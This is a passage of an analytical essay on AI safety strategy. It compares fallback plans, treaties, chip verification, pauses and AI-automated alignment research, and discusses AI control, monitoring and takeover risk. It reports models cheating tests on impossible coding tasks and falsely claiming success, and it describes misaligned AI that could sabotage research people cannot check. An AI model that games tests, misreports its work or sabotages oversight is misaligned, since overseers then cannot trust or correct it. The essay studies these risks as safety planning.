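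The second calculation depends heavily on the fallbacks being independent. Suppose they are three alignment techniques, each with a 70 percent chance of working if alignment is easy but only 10 percent if it is hard. If the two cases are equally likely, each technique still has a 40 percent chance on average. But the chance that at least one works is now 97 percent if alignment is easy and 27 percent if it is hard, which averages 62 percent.

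A fourth technique of the same kind would raise the total only to 67 percent. A fourth fallback that also had a 40 percent chance of working, but for unrelated reasons, would raise it to 77 percent. A fallback that never helped in the easy world but had a 40 percent chance in the hard one would also raise it to 77 percent, even though its average chance is only 20 percent. A planner choosing a fallback should therefore ask how likely it is to work when the others have failed.

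### Dickens's reading of Google's plan

In *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, Dickens (2026) applies this reasoning to AI companies. He calls a plan "depth-first" if it follows one path and fails when any step fails. A "breadth-first" plan takes several actions that depend on different conditions, so that one can succeed where another fails. He also wants breadth within each part of a plan, but thinks it matters most at the first branching, where the most probability is at stake.

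Dickens's example of a depth-first plan is Google DeepMind's, which he considers the best from any leading AI company. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out this research plan for AI that matches the top 1 percent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. Dickens identifies eight conditions that the plan depends on and says it fails if any one of them does.

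| Dickens's condition | Comparison with Google's plan |
|---|---|
| AI improves at a fairly predictable pace, without large jumps | Half right. Google assumes no large jumps for a given increase in computing power, data and research effort. It expects that progress could accelerate sharply in calendar time. |
| There will be enough time to develop safeguards | Right. Google expects to need AI's help to keep up. |
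| Somebody can tell which level of capability is dangerous | Right. Google sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and links them to test scores. |
| Tests can bring out dangerous capabilities | Right. Google acknowledges that outsiders might find a way to get much more out of a model after its release. |
| The AI that helps with alignment is itself aligned, or its misalignment is easy to spot, or it doesn't need to be aligned | Too generous. Google thinks only an aligned AI can be relied on for this. |
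| Google will spend enough computing power on alignment | Right for superintelligence. Google says it may need to invest more and leaves the details for later. |
| AI that is useful enough to solve alignment is not an existential threat | Right for superintelligence. |
| AI short of superintelligence can solve alignment | Right for superintelligence. |

The last four conditions concern using AI to align its successors. Google calls this a key part of safety if superintelligence ever arrives, but leaves superintelligence to future work. Shah and colleagues describe automated alignment research as a way to speed up their work, not as its main aim. Google could therefore succeed at what the plan covers even if some of these conditions failed. But Dickens is right that the plan would not get humanity safely to superintelligence unless they were met.

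The wording of the first condition matters because it ties progress to inputs rather than to time. A commenter on *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* observes that the measured ability of Anthropic's models has risen steadily over time, except for a jump with Claude Mythos, which was also a much larger model. That jump would contradict a forecast of steady progress over time, but not Google's assumption, because the inputs jumped too.

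The fifth condition is the most important correction. Dickens praises the two lines of defence in Google's plan as a small example of breadth: training a model to be aligned, and using monitoring and security to prevent severe harm if the training fails. But Shah and colleagues say that only the first line lets AI align its successors. An aligned model would do its best at the task, while a misaligned one could sabotage research that people can't easily check, even if monitors kept it from doing immediate damage. The plan therefore has little breadth on the way to superintelligence, even though it has two defences against a disaster today.

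Dickens says his list is incomplete, and two conditions are worth adding. Google's safeguards against misuse achieve much less if other developers don't adopt similar ones, since criminals can switch to a less secure model. The plan also assumes that developers will keep building AI in roughly the current way. If progress stalled, much of the research would no longer be needed, but the danger would also fade. If a new approach replaced the current one, Google would have to rethink the plan. A list of conditions is more useful when it includes what happens if each one fails.

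Dickens would like companies to publish what they will do if a step in their main plan fails, and laws to require plans for a list of possible futures, such as slow and fast AI progress. His model is a report by Barnett and Scher that considers four futures and what would have to go right in each. He suggests concentrating on the paths with the fewest conditions, but concedes that the chance of all the conditions holding matters more than their number, since a path with one condition that is 30 percent likely to hold is worse than a path with eight that are each 90 percent likely.

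One commenter doubts that a breadth-first plan could exist, because people would need a chain of AI systems in which each reliably aligns the next. In planning terms, he thinks the chain is a landmark, meaning a step that every successful plan must include. That may be true for anybody who wants superintelligence soon, and their plan would then need breadth in the form of several ways to secure each link. But a lasting ban would avoid the chain. Another commenter suggests collecting many measures that take few resources and don't interfere with one another. This is sensible, but it excludes the most important alternatives because they conflict. For example, a company can't both race for the lead and pause.

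### The multiple-stage fallacy

Long lists of conditions can also mislead in the other direction, by making an outcome look too unlikely. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky discusses an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to survive and gave him a 50 percent chance at each. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had survived four. By Silver's numbers he then had a 25 percent chance of winning the nomination, but prediction markets put it at 74 percent. Trump went on to win.

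Yudkowsky identifies three errors in arguments of this kind:

1. People estimate the later stages as they look today. They should estimate them as they would look if all the earlier stages had succeeded, which would mean that the world was different from what they expected.
2. They overlook other routes to the goal, so some of the listed stages may not be necessary.
3. They avoid extreme numbers. Anyone who lists enough stages and gives each a moderate probability can make any outcome look nearly impossible.

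The eight conditions illustrate the first error. Suppose each has a 98 percent chance of holding in an easy world and an 82 percent chance in a hard one, and the two worlds are equally likely. Each condition still has a 90 percent chance on average, but the chance that all eight hold is 53 percent, rather than the 43 percent it would be if they were independent. If the first seven hold, the world is probably the easy one, so the eighth has a 94 percent chance.

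The third error can be larger. If the true figure for each condition is 97 percent and a cautious planner estimates 90, the calculation gives 43 percent when the right answer is 78. It is just as possible that the estimate of 90 is too high. If the true figure is 80, the right answer is only 17 percent.

Multiplying the probabilities of successive stages is valid if each probability assumes that the earlier stages succeeded. Several people who replied to Yudkowsky therefore disliked the word "fallacy". One quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who said its best forecasters used the method all the time. Another worried more about people whose overly simple models make them overconfident. Both points are fair, and Silver's one famous miss does not show that the method usually gives answers that are too low. Yudkowsky's list is best used to check such calculations.

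Several of Dickens's conditions probably hold or fail together. If AI improves without large jumps, there is more likely to be time for safeguards. If alignment is easy, weaker and less dangerous AI can probably solve it. Two of the conditions might instead work against each other, because a company that finds alignment easy may see less reason to spend computing power on it. Dickens gives no probabilities, so he hasn't multiplied them wrongly, and his fifth condition includes alternatives.

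A shared cause therefore makes a long chain more likely to succeed and a set of fallbacks less likely to. In the examples here, the chain's chance of success rises from 43 to 53 percent, while the chance that at least one of the three fallbacks works falls from 78 to 62 percent. The fallbacks are still the better bet, but by 9 points instead of 35. Dickens's advice holds up best if planners look for fallbacks that fail for different reasons, rather than just for more of them.

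### Verification before a pause

A verified pause shows how dependencies turn into dates. The table uses invented durations for the earlier graph.

| Step | Years needed | Can start |
|---|---|---|
| Design monitoring devices for chips | 3 | Now |
| Replace most chips in data centres | 2 | After the design is finished |
| Negotiate a treaty | 2 | Now |
| Recruit and train inspectors | 1 | Now |

A pause that relies on monitoring devices could start in five years at the earliest, because the new chips can't be made until the design is finished. Finishing the treaty a year sooner would not make the pause start any sooner. Each year's delay in starting the research, however, would delay the pause by a year. A pause that relied on inspectors alone could start in two years, but they might miss more violations.

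Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* suggests that AI could help develop monitoring devices for chips and ways to inspect a data centre without exposing its secrets. If that cut the design work from three years to one, the total would fall from five years to three, most of it spent replacing hardware. Planners could shorten the replacement too if chip makers left room for monitoring devices in the chips they sell now.

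Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" for pausing, when AI is capable enough to greatly improve safety work but can't yet overpower humanity. If governments can hold AI back for only a limited time, waiting until then lets people use AI to get more safety work done during the pause. But Carlsmith also argues that early restraint could make later restraint easier by giving governments practice, allies and infrastructure, and that people have good reason to doubt anyone who promises to race ahead and stop at the last moment.

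Both views favour starting work on verification early. A late pause needs inspectors and devices that are ready when it begins, and both the best period for pausing and the political support for it may be short. Verification that is ready early can be kept until it is needed. But if a frightening accident made governments willing to act for two years, a five-year programme that began after the accident would finish too late.

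The value of verification research still depends on whether governments are willing. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that they are, and new research raises the chance of working verification from 40 to 80 percent. The chance of having both then rises from 4 to 8 percent. If a proven method also raised the chance of willing governments to 20 percent, the chance of having both would be 16 percent.

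### Using AI to make AI safe

The second case appears to be circular. People want AI to solve alignment because superintelligence may arrive before human researchers finish. But they seem to need an AI that is already aligned before they can rely on its alignment research. Leahy and colleagues, whom Carlsmith quotes, call this an "ordering error", since "we first need to achieve alignment to safely and effectively leverage AIs".

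If two waystations each strictly require the other to exist first, neither can be reached. Hoffmann and colleagues' program also finds cycles in its graphs, and it can remove them by dropping some of the links because many are only advice about what to do first. To escape the cycle in AI safety, someone similarly has to show that one of the links is not strict.

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, argues that the circle breaks by degrees. The AI that does the research does not have to be a superintelligence, only as good as the best human experts. It also doesn't have to start with the work that is hardest to check. He proposes roughly this order:

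1. People automate *empirical* alignment research first, because they can test its results by experiment.
2. They use large amounts of this research to get better at judging AI's work and predicting its behaviour.
3. With those methods, they automate *conceptual* research, such as devising overall strategies, where no experiment gives the answer in time.
4. The AI systems that can do both kinds of research help to align more capable ones.

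People might not need great conceptual advances to reach the third step. Carlsmith compares this to building an AI physicist, which might not require its builders to do much physics.

The second step is central to the argument, and Carlsmith suggests several experiments for it. Developers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields could use the AI to reproduce them. They could hide subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure how many more mistakes people find with an AI's help. They could also train an AI on easy problems and test it on medium ones, to predict how it will do on hard ones whose answers nobody can check.

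By late 2026 the first step was well under way, since AI agents had beaten experienced researchers at reducing several measurable kinds of bad behaviour. Much less evidence supports the move from the second step to the third. Carlsmith himself says such experiments are harder to run in subjects like philosophy, where experts disagree about the right answers.

Bowkis and colleagues examine the fourth step. In their model, each generation of AI helps to produce a safety assessment of the next, and developers deploy the next generation if the assessment is good enough. An assessment could be badly wrong even if no AI was trying to deceive anyone, and the generation deployed because of it would then help to assess its successor. The table shows how the chance of missing an error in each assessment, given that all earlier assessments were sound, affects the outcome over ten generations.

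| Chance of a missed error | First assessment | Tenth assessment | Chance that all ten are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves each time | 5% | 0.01% | 90% |
| Stays the same | 5% | 5% | 60% |
| Grows by a fifth each time | 5% | 26% | 24% |

Carlsmith's argument works if better methods make errors rarer with each generation. Bowkis and colleagues expect the work to become harder to check, because more capable AI produces more complicated research and has more ways to misbehave. They report that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 percent of samples. Newer models have replaced both, and people can catch most such errors, but both companies had tried to train their models not to behave this way.

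Experiments with planted mistakes could show whether the error rate is rising or falling, and a developer could stop if it rose. But they would measure only the kinds of mistake that people think to plant. This leaves Carlsmith's first two steps largely sound and the last two in real doubt.

A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* adds that research on making AI more capable may be easier to automate than alignment research. Companies can judge it by results such as revenue, and can try again after a failure. Alignment research depends more on fallible human judgement, and one failure could be final. Carlsmith accepts much of this but expects commercial demand to help somewhat, because companies also need ways to check AI's work in fields such as biology. That help could come too late if companies automate AI research first.

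Deliberate sabotage by the AI would make every step harder. Carlsmith thinks that the first AI systems able to do this research may not be scheming, and that developers might detect and correct those that are. As a last resort, he would consider taking testable research from an AI that might be scheming, but he finds the idea frightening and would stop as soon as possible. His reluctance fits Google's view that monitoring alone is a poor basis for aligning the next model.

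The circular dependence is therefore weaker than it looks, but breaking it takes time, which is why Carlsmith wants capability restraint even if automated research works. Restraint and automated research also help each other, since a pause would give AI-assisted research more time and AI could speed up work on verification. Neither has to wait for the other, because people can already use today's AI for verification research and for alignment research that they can test.

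## Whole plans compared: slowdown, shutdown, rivalry and racing

Planners who agree that restraint and AI-assisted research can help each other still disagree about how much of each to aim for. Whole plans differ in how much time they gain for safety work, who has to cooperate, and what people do with that time.

### Greenblatt's plans

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025), chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sorts plans by the political will they require. With more political will, developers can work on safety for longer before somebody less careful catches up.

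| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Major governments, in close cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company | Little, and with limited computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none, so the priority is to build political will |

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. He nevertheless concludes that most effort should go into Plans C and D, in which the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most.

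This can make sense even though Plan A is much safer. Suppose the world has a 50 percent chance of ending up in Plan D, where the risk of takeover is 40 percent. A campaign that moved one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A would lower the overall risk by 0.33 points. Research that cut the risk within Plan D from 40 to 39 percent would lower it by 0.5 points. The campaign would be the better choice if it cost less than two thirds as much as the research.

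### Plan A in *AI 2040*

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has worked out a Plan A in far more detail. Its earlier forecast, *AI 2027*, reached Vice President JD Vance, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Its *AI 2040*, released in July 2026, is a recommendation rather than a forecast, and describes a world that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, a blogger and contributor to the project's scenario, explains the reasoning in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The scenario assumes that the United States makes good choices throughout, while other countries follow their own interests and cheat when it benefits them.

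1. **The deal.** In the late 2020s a series of alarming advances convinces the US government that it can't control AI while the race with China continues. It proposes joint regulation. China accepts because it has similar fears and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be a gain.
2. **Oversight of computing power.** The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace the existing ones, finding an estimated 98.5 percent. They move these chips to licensed data centres that each side can inspect. The monitoring equipment would take one to two years to prepare.
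3. **Capped capability.** From the early 2030s, companies train stronger AI up to a ceiling that both governments raise at the same rate. People everywhere get access to the results.
4. **The pause.** In the mid-2030s, governments stop the increase at about the level of the best human experts. Vast numbers of AI systems at this level then work on alignment and on most of the world's other problems.
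5. **The handoff.** Around 2040, once people are confident that these systems are aligned, they give them the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons. Humans go on making ordinary policy. In the story, superintelligence follows soon afterwards, though Alexander would let the AI systems wait until 2100 if they needed to.

During the pause, safety depends mainly on control, which means preventing an AI from doing serious damage even if it tries to. Data centres' outside connections would be so slow that an AI would need decades to copy itself out. AI systems from other companies and countries would monitor its actions and report anything suspicious to people. Alexander accepts that these measures would not contain a superintelligence, so the plan stops short of building one until alignment is solved.

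The plan also tries to give people reasons to keep it going. Governments would share out the wealth from AI, starting at $25,000 a person in 2033 and rising to $1.6 million in 2035. Each superpower would put data centres where the other could easily destroy them, China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. This "mutually assured compute destruction" is a version of the sabotage threat that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed.

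The plan's growth forecasts are probably too high. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), takes the plan seriously but thinks it is too optimistic about the economy. He adds that its main steps would still make sense with much slower growth. That seems right for the inspections and the pause, but slower growth would also mean smaller payments, which would win less public support.

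*AI 2040* also sketches four alternatives:

- In **Plan B**, the United States fights China over AI, sabotaging rival projects to gain time.
- In **Plan C**, the leading developer "burns the lead", spending its few months' advantage on safety.
- In **Plan D**, developers race to superintelligence. Mowshowitz thinks the world is still mostly on this path.
- In **Plan S**, governments shut down AI development. AI research becomes as taboo as human cloning, and progress slows at least tenfold.

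Under Plan C, a company has to decide when to stop. With only months available, it can't have both a large margin of safety early on and a long period of work with the most capable assistants. It could pause as soon as it might be unable to control anything smarter. The *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* instead recommends accepting some risk of losing control at the earlier stages, to leave more time for making the handoff safe.

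### Barnett and Scher's four scenarios

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), from MIRI's governance team, compares four ways the world could respond to advanced AI. It rates each for four dangers: loss of control, misuse, war, and "lock-in", where a bad regime or set of values becomes permanent.

| Scenario | What has to go right | Ratings of the dangers | Where it could lead |
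|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Governments agree on the danger and can find, monitor and shut down AI chips | Lock-in medium, the rest low | Careful development after the halt, perhaps decades later |
| US National Project | The United States keeps its lead, prevents theft and war, aligns its AI, and gains a decisive advantage without a power grab at home | Misuse low, the rest high | An off switch, if the project recognises that it is too dangerous |
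| Light-Touch | Defences keep up with attacks, and private companies stay in charge as AI becomes vital to national security | Loss of control and misuse high, war and lock-in medium | An off switch or a national project |
| Threat of Sabotage | Rivals can see and damage one another's projects, but terrorists can't steal from them | War high, loss of control and lock-in medium, misuse low | An off switch, if rivals can agree on verification |

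An *off switch* is the technical and legal ability to stop dangerous AI development, while a *halt* is the decision to use it. Someone who doubts that AI will escape control could still want the switch, because the monitoring it requires would also help against terrorism. Barnett and Scher want governments to build the switch now and expect it to be needed later.

All three of the other scenarios could lead to an off switch, but each would make it difficult to get there. The leaders of a national project would have to notice, while they were still ahead, that their strategy was failing. In a stand-off based on sabotage, each state needs to see into its rivals' projects, which could make inspection easier to accept. But an actual attack would destroy any trust between them. The light-touch world has the most time to prepare, provided that governments start before the danger is obvious.

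The ratings come from researchers who favour a halt, and the low ones seem to apply to a halt that lasts. Barnett and Scher themselves list "not a complete strategy" among the disadvantages of a halt, since somebody must eventually decide how to resume development.

MIRI's researchers have since drafted an international agreement for a halt. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computing power used to train any AI, track the chips, and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. People could keep using existing AI. In late 2025, the researchers thought that the agreement would be technically sufficient, but that better AI could make it less effective and that the political will for it did not yet exist.

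Plan A would need much of the same inspection system as MIRI's proposal. Once governments have that system, Plan A would have them let AI advance to the level of human experts under supervision, whereas MIRI wants them to stop AI development.

### How long a deal would hold

The main argument against a shutdown is that it would not last. Alexander points out that the START and New START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades, but Russia suspended New START in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If a shutdown collapsed, the race would resume, perhaps with little gained from the delay.

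Cheating also gets easier over time. The 1.5 percent of chips that inspectors miss could power a secret project, and as chips and algorithms improve, a small laboratory could eventually build what now takes a huge data centre. Meanwhile people would remain exposed to nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers that AI might reduce. Alexander concludes that people should get what they want from the deal within a decade or two.

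A simple model shows how much this matters. Let *a* be the rate at which researchers solve safety and *b* the rate at which the deal breaks, both constant. The chance that they solve safety first is

a / (a + b)

Suppose solving safety takes 15 years on average under a shutdown, but only six under a slowdown because AI helps with the research. Using that AI adds a 20 percent risk of disaster. If deals last 10 years on average, the shutdown succeeds with probability (1/15) / (1/15 + 1/10), or 40 percent. Under the slowdown, safety is solved in time with probability (1/6) / (1/6 + 1/10), or 62.5 percent. Disaster is avoided in 80 percent of those cases, so the slowdown's overall chance of success is 50 percent.

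| Average life of the deal | Shutdown succeeds | Slowdown succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 12% | 20% |
| 10 years | 40% | 50% |
| 15 years | 50% | 57% |
| 30 years | 67% | 67% |
| 60 years | 80% | 73% |

The 15 years, the six years and the 20 percent are all invented, though there is at least a guess for the life of the deal. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A gives its deal about a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. At a constant rate, that implies an average life of about 15 years, which favours the slowdown slightly.

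The model is highly simplified. It assumes that the deal lasts equally long under both plans, though payments to voters might make a slowdown more popular and powerful AI might make the deal more tempting to break. It also assumes that a broken deal means failure, that nobody can revive one, and that people can recognize a real solution. Finally, the rates would not stay constant, since a deal is probably most fragile when a new leader takes office.

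The strongest case for Plan S is that the race might not resume at once if the deal broke. One reader of *AI 2040* proposed that governments destroy most AI chips, the factories that make them, and the specialised machines those factories need. The reader estimated that rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years, during which governments could revive the deal. If rebuilding took 10 years and safety research continued throughout, the shutdown's chance of success in the 10-year case would rise from 40 to 69 percent. The deal would still have a 60 percent chance of breaking first, and there would then be a 51 percent chance that ten more years were too few, which gives a 31 percent chance of failure (0.6 × 0.51).

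Some evidence suggests that rebuilding would take a long time. Another reader noted that China has been working since about 2019 on its own version of the most advanced chip-making machine. It reportedly finished a prototype in 2025, with help from former employees of the leading manufacturer, and hoped to make working chips by 2028. But engineers who had built such machines before would probably be faster, especially if governments had kept the designs.

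One of the authors replied that dismantling the industry was "plausibly as good or better than Plan A". The main worry was secret projects. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips would give a country little advantage while everyone else had advanced AI, but could give it a decisive one if the rest of the world had given up its chips. The reader thought spies would have a better than 70 percent chance of finding such a project, and that most of its chips would wear out in about five years.

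Under Plan A, the stock of computing power would keep growing, so if the deal broke, a renewed race would start with far more chips than today's. The researcher Tom Davidson calls this stock "dry tinder". The threat to destroy data centres is partly meant to address this problem, but the destruction would have to work very quickly, and the target country would by then have many robots to rebuild with. Plan S would have a milder version of the problem if companies could go on designing better chips, so another reader would ban that research too.

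### Whether AI would help or mislead safety researchers

In the model, the two plans are equally good if relying on AI researchers adds a risk of 9 / (*L* + 15), where *L* is the average life of the deal in years. For a deal that lasts 15 years on average, this is 30 percent. Anyone who thinks the added risk is higher should prefer the shutdown, unless AI speeds up the work more than the example assumes.

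In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, Nate Soares of MIRI praises *AI 2040* as the best concrete vision of a good future he has seen, but expects people who work with AI on alignment to converge on wrong answers. He thinks the honest finding would probably be that nobody can safely reach superintelligence with anything like current methods, and he thinks people would push on regardless.

Alexander replies that AI at the level of the best human experts may not yet be dangerous enough to work consistently against people. Even if it is, Alexander argues, people could still use control to get useful work from it, and they would first use that work to make the AI more trustworthy. Carlsmith defends the same gradual approach. Its weakness is that control doesn't show whether an answer is right when people can't check it.

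The handoff also requires AI that is good at philosophy, because that AI would help decide what values AI should have. One of the plan's authors agreed that this ability may not come by default and wished the team had thought about it more.

Supporters of a shutdown have to explain what people would do with the time. The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok asked what anyone could have learned about making Claude Mythos safe if development had paused in 2023. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote Plan A, answered that the plan moves quickly to AI that matches the best experts and pauses there rather than at today's level, when researchers have something relevant to study and much more help. The objection is more serious for Plan S, which would stop earlier.

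Some readers answered that the time should go into enhancing human intelligence. The author who replied thought that raising the whole population's intelligence by three standard deviations would take at least 40 years, even with rapid progress. Enhancing a smaller group might not be safer, since many very intelligent people already work on building superintelligence. The reader who proposed dismantling the chip industry hoped the world would become more peaceful on its own. France and Germany, enemies for much of the past century, are now close partners, but their example is weak support for a plan that might last 15 years because the change took decades and followed a second world war.

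Mowshowitz agrees with critics that Plan A is needed only if alignment is fairly hard, and works only if it isn't too hard. The same formula shows where a deal helps most. The next table compares a 15-year deal with a one-year lead and leaves out the extra risk from AI.

| Average time needed to solve safety | One-year lead | 15-year deal | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 67% | 97% | 30 points |
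| 6 years | 14% | 71% | 57 points |
| 60 years | 2% | 20% | 18 points |

Someone who expects to need 60 years should therefore put most effort into making a deal last longer. That is close to MIRI's position.

### Whether anyone would heed a warning

Soares thinks Plan A could be worth attempting, though he doubts it would work as written. It might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S, and he can imagine an especially competent and lucky humanity surviving that way. For him, then, Plan A is valuable mainly as a waystation to a shutdown.

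The switch would be easier than stopping a race, because governments would already know where the chips are and have inspectors inside the data centres. They would still need to recognise the warning and act on it. The reader who wanted to dismantle the chip industry imagined how this might go wrong:

- An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new training method, and academics notice that its AI seems subtly smarter.
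- The American regulator has 200 staff, who are also dealing with complaints about bias, foreign competitors and the effect of an offshore data centre on fish.
- Before it reaches an understanding with its Indian counterpart, companies in Europe and America have copied the method.
- Months later, a test suggests that the method makes AI more likely to scheme. By then the president would have to threaten other leaders to get it withdrawn, over a score that may mean nothing.

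The story is invented, but each step resembles how bureaucracies ordinarily behave. The story is a good reason to prefer controls on chips, which inspectors can count, to controls that need a judgement about every new technique. Alexander hopes that AI forecasters will help voters and officials make better decisions. They could help the overworked regulator, but would be much less help with leaders who understand the warning and would rather ignore it.

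The payments in Plan A could also make a switch harder. By the mid-2030s the average citizen would depend on AI for most of their income, and a shutdown would end that income. The payments discourage people from breaking the deal, but they would also discourage people from abandoning the plan when it is failing.

### Whether governments can slow algorithms

Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with fewer chips, which weakens any plan that relies on counting chips. Plan A calls for most progress to come from larger training runs, because governments can see and limit them. It would also require companies to publish their research, partly so that they gain less from racing to find better methods.

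One reader objected that publishing would spread the knowledge that makes chips unnecessary. If anybody could read about a much more efficient way for AI to learn, inspecting large data centres would no longer prevent superintelligence. The reader would restrict publication, as the United States has long done for sensitive radar technology and nuclear weapons, and would ideally ban paid AI research. MIRI's draft agreement also covers research.

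The authors were open to tougher rules if there was the political will for them, but thought that limits on speech would make it harder for outsiders to judge whether AI was safe. Another commenter argued that if only the American and Chinese governments knew an extremely efficient method, each could use it in secret on a modest number of chips. The deal would hold only if both were too afraid of the result to try.

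The size of the danger depends on how fast algorithms improve. In the paper's scenario, a secret Chinese project has chips equivalent to about 500,000 of Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip, when the world has about 200 million. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed each year, then after just under nine years the secret project could do what originally took all 200 million chips. If regulation halved the rate of improvement, the largest slowdown expected in the dismantling proposal, this would take about 17 years. The deal lasts 15 years on average, which is longer than nine years but shorter than 17, so even moderately successful regulation would be very valuable.

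A sudden breakthrough would upset these calculations. Commenters on a copy of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* thought that large advances made with little computing power have been rare, and saw no clear reason to expect more of them under Plan A. Another reader estimated that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing. If so, limiting chips also slows algorithmic progress. A contributor to the project favours keeping chips scarce from the start while letting algorithms improve slowly, and thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years by itself. This approach would include most of Plan A's inspections but not its vast data centres, and it deserves more attention than it usually gets when the choice is framed as Plan A or Plan S.

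### Whether such a deal is politically possible

According to Friedman, individual authors give Plan A only a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening. They also estimate a 48 percent chance that the deal, once made, would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. Together, these estimates imply about a 2 to 8 percent chance that governments make the deal and it survives ten years intact.

Friedman argues that the authors mistake a shared danger for a deal both sides could accept. China would gain access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington would be least willing to make. A deal that preserved the American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Mowshowitz concedes that even a wise American president might find no terms both governments would accept. He still thinks the large gains from cooperation make a deal possible, as with past agreements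 that looked hopeless before they were signed.

The plan also requires each government to do something it is especially bad at. The American government would have to direct private companies and reorganise their data centres within a few years, despite Congress, the courts and the states. The Chinese government would have to open sensitive facilities to foreign auditors. One reader added that a deal could enrich ordinary Chinese people while weakening the Communist Party leaders who would have to sign it. Another replied that those leaders would lose even more if America reached superintelligence first, but this would persuade only leaders who expect superintelligence.

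Friedman also has practical objections. The plan has to cover about 99 percent of the world's AI computing power, but by its own assessment, work on essential parts of verification is late or has not started. Taiwan, the Netherlands and other countries that supply chips or machinery would want something in return for taking part. A data centre within easy reach of an enemy could also make a crisis worse, because its owner might feel pressure to use it before losing it.

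Time is also short. In the story, AI is the deciding issue in the 2028 presidential election, the winner chooses a plan in 2029, and the inspection system is ready in 2030. One author told a reader that his median estimate for the arrival of advanced AI was 2028 or 2029. If it arrives that early, the deal will come too late unless governments begin before the election.

Friedman would start with narrower steps, such as crisis hotlines, shared tests for a few catastrophic abilities, and limited inspections of civilian data centres. Being able to stop has some support in the industry. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that Anthropic thinks the world should be able to slow or temporarily pause work on the most advanced AI. This is close to Barnett and Scher's off switch, and a company can support it without agreeing to any particular pause.

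These objections are convincing against Plan A as a single grand bargain in three years. They are at least as strong against Plan S, under which governments would accept similar inspections and get less in return. Working towards either plan could still make sense, depending on what a partial success would leave in place. Greenblatt, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, calls Plan A unlikely but thinks pushing for something like it is worthwhile, since strong verification and openness would help even if governments carried out the rest badly.

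### Doubts that superintelligence is near

Many critics reject the whole comparison. The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds *AI 2040* so implausible that he isn't sure where to begin. He sees an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful and people like him who don't. The writer Ramez Naam thinks steeply diminishing returns will keep AI from rapidly improving itself through software alone. He considers the plan's controls a "recipe for authoritarianism" aimed at an invented threat, though he supports independent audits of AI companies.

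Mowshowitz agrees that anyone who holds these views should oppose Plan A, since on those views it would have real drawbacks and no benefits. He replies to Naam that the plan's forecast doesn't rely on software alone, because AI would also build chips and robots. Recent progress, including OpenAI's research agents, counts against the more sceptical forecasts. But it doesn't refute Lee, who questions how much power extreme intelligence would bring.

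Vitalik Buterin says he can't tell which side is right. He would join the critics if he were confident that AI would remain a normal technology. If he were confident that superintelligence was coming by 2030, he would be closer to supporting the plan, which he calls naive but less naive than the alternatives. He suggests that the two sides agree in advance on events that would justify a slowdown, such as a terrible pandemic or unemployment above 25 percent. Both sides could accept this because each expects its own forecast about such events to be right.

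Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts anyone would honour it, because people have repeatedly ignored supposed red lines once AI crossed them. A law that took effect automatically would be harder to ignore than a promise. The events would also have to come early enough for governments to build the inspections that a slowdown needs. By the time AI had put a quarter of the workforce out of a job, they might have very little time left to do so.

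## Judging which waystations are robust across scenarios

Planners may have to act before anyone knows how near superintelligence is or how hard alignment will be. Many therefore look for "robust" waystations, meaning ones that would be worth reaching whatever the answers turn out to be. But the word has at least four meanings, and a waystation can be robust in one sense but not another.

### Four meanings of "robust"

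Suppose a funder has to choose between a treaty that slows AI development, automated alignment research, and a combination of verification methods and better security at AI companies. The funder scores how well things would go with each waystation in three scenarios. The scores are invented, and higher is better.

| | Hard alignment, much time | Hard alignment, little time | Easy alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
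| Treaty | 80 | 30 | 40 |
| Automated alignment research | 40 | 10 | 95 |
| Verification and security | 55 | 35 | 60 |

Each waystation has the top score in one scenario. The funder could compare them by expected value, multiplying each score by the chance of its scenario and adding up the results. Reasonable people could put the chances at 30, 20 and 50 percent, in the order of the columns, which gives automated research the highest expected value, at 61.5 points (0.3 × 40 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.5 × 95). They could also put them at 60, 20 and 20 percent, which gives the treaty the highest, at 62.

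A funder who trusts neither might choose the waystation with the highest worst-case score. That is verification and security, whose lowest score is 35, compared with 30 for the treaty and 10 for automated research.

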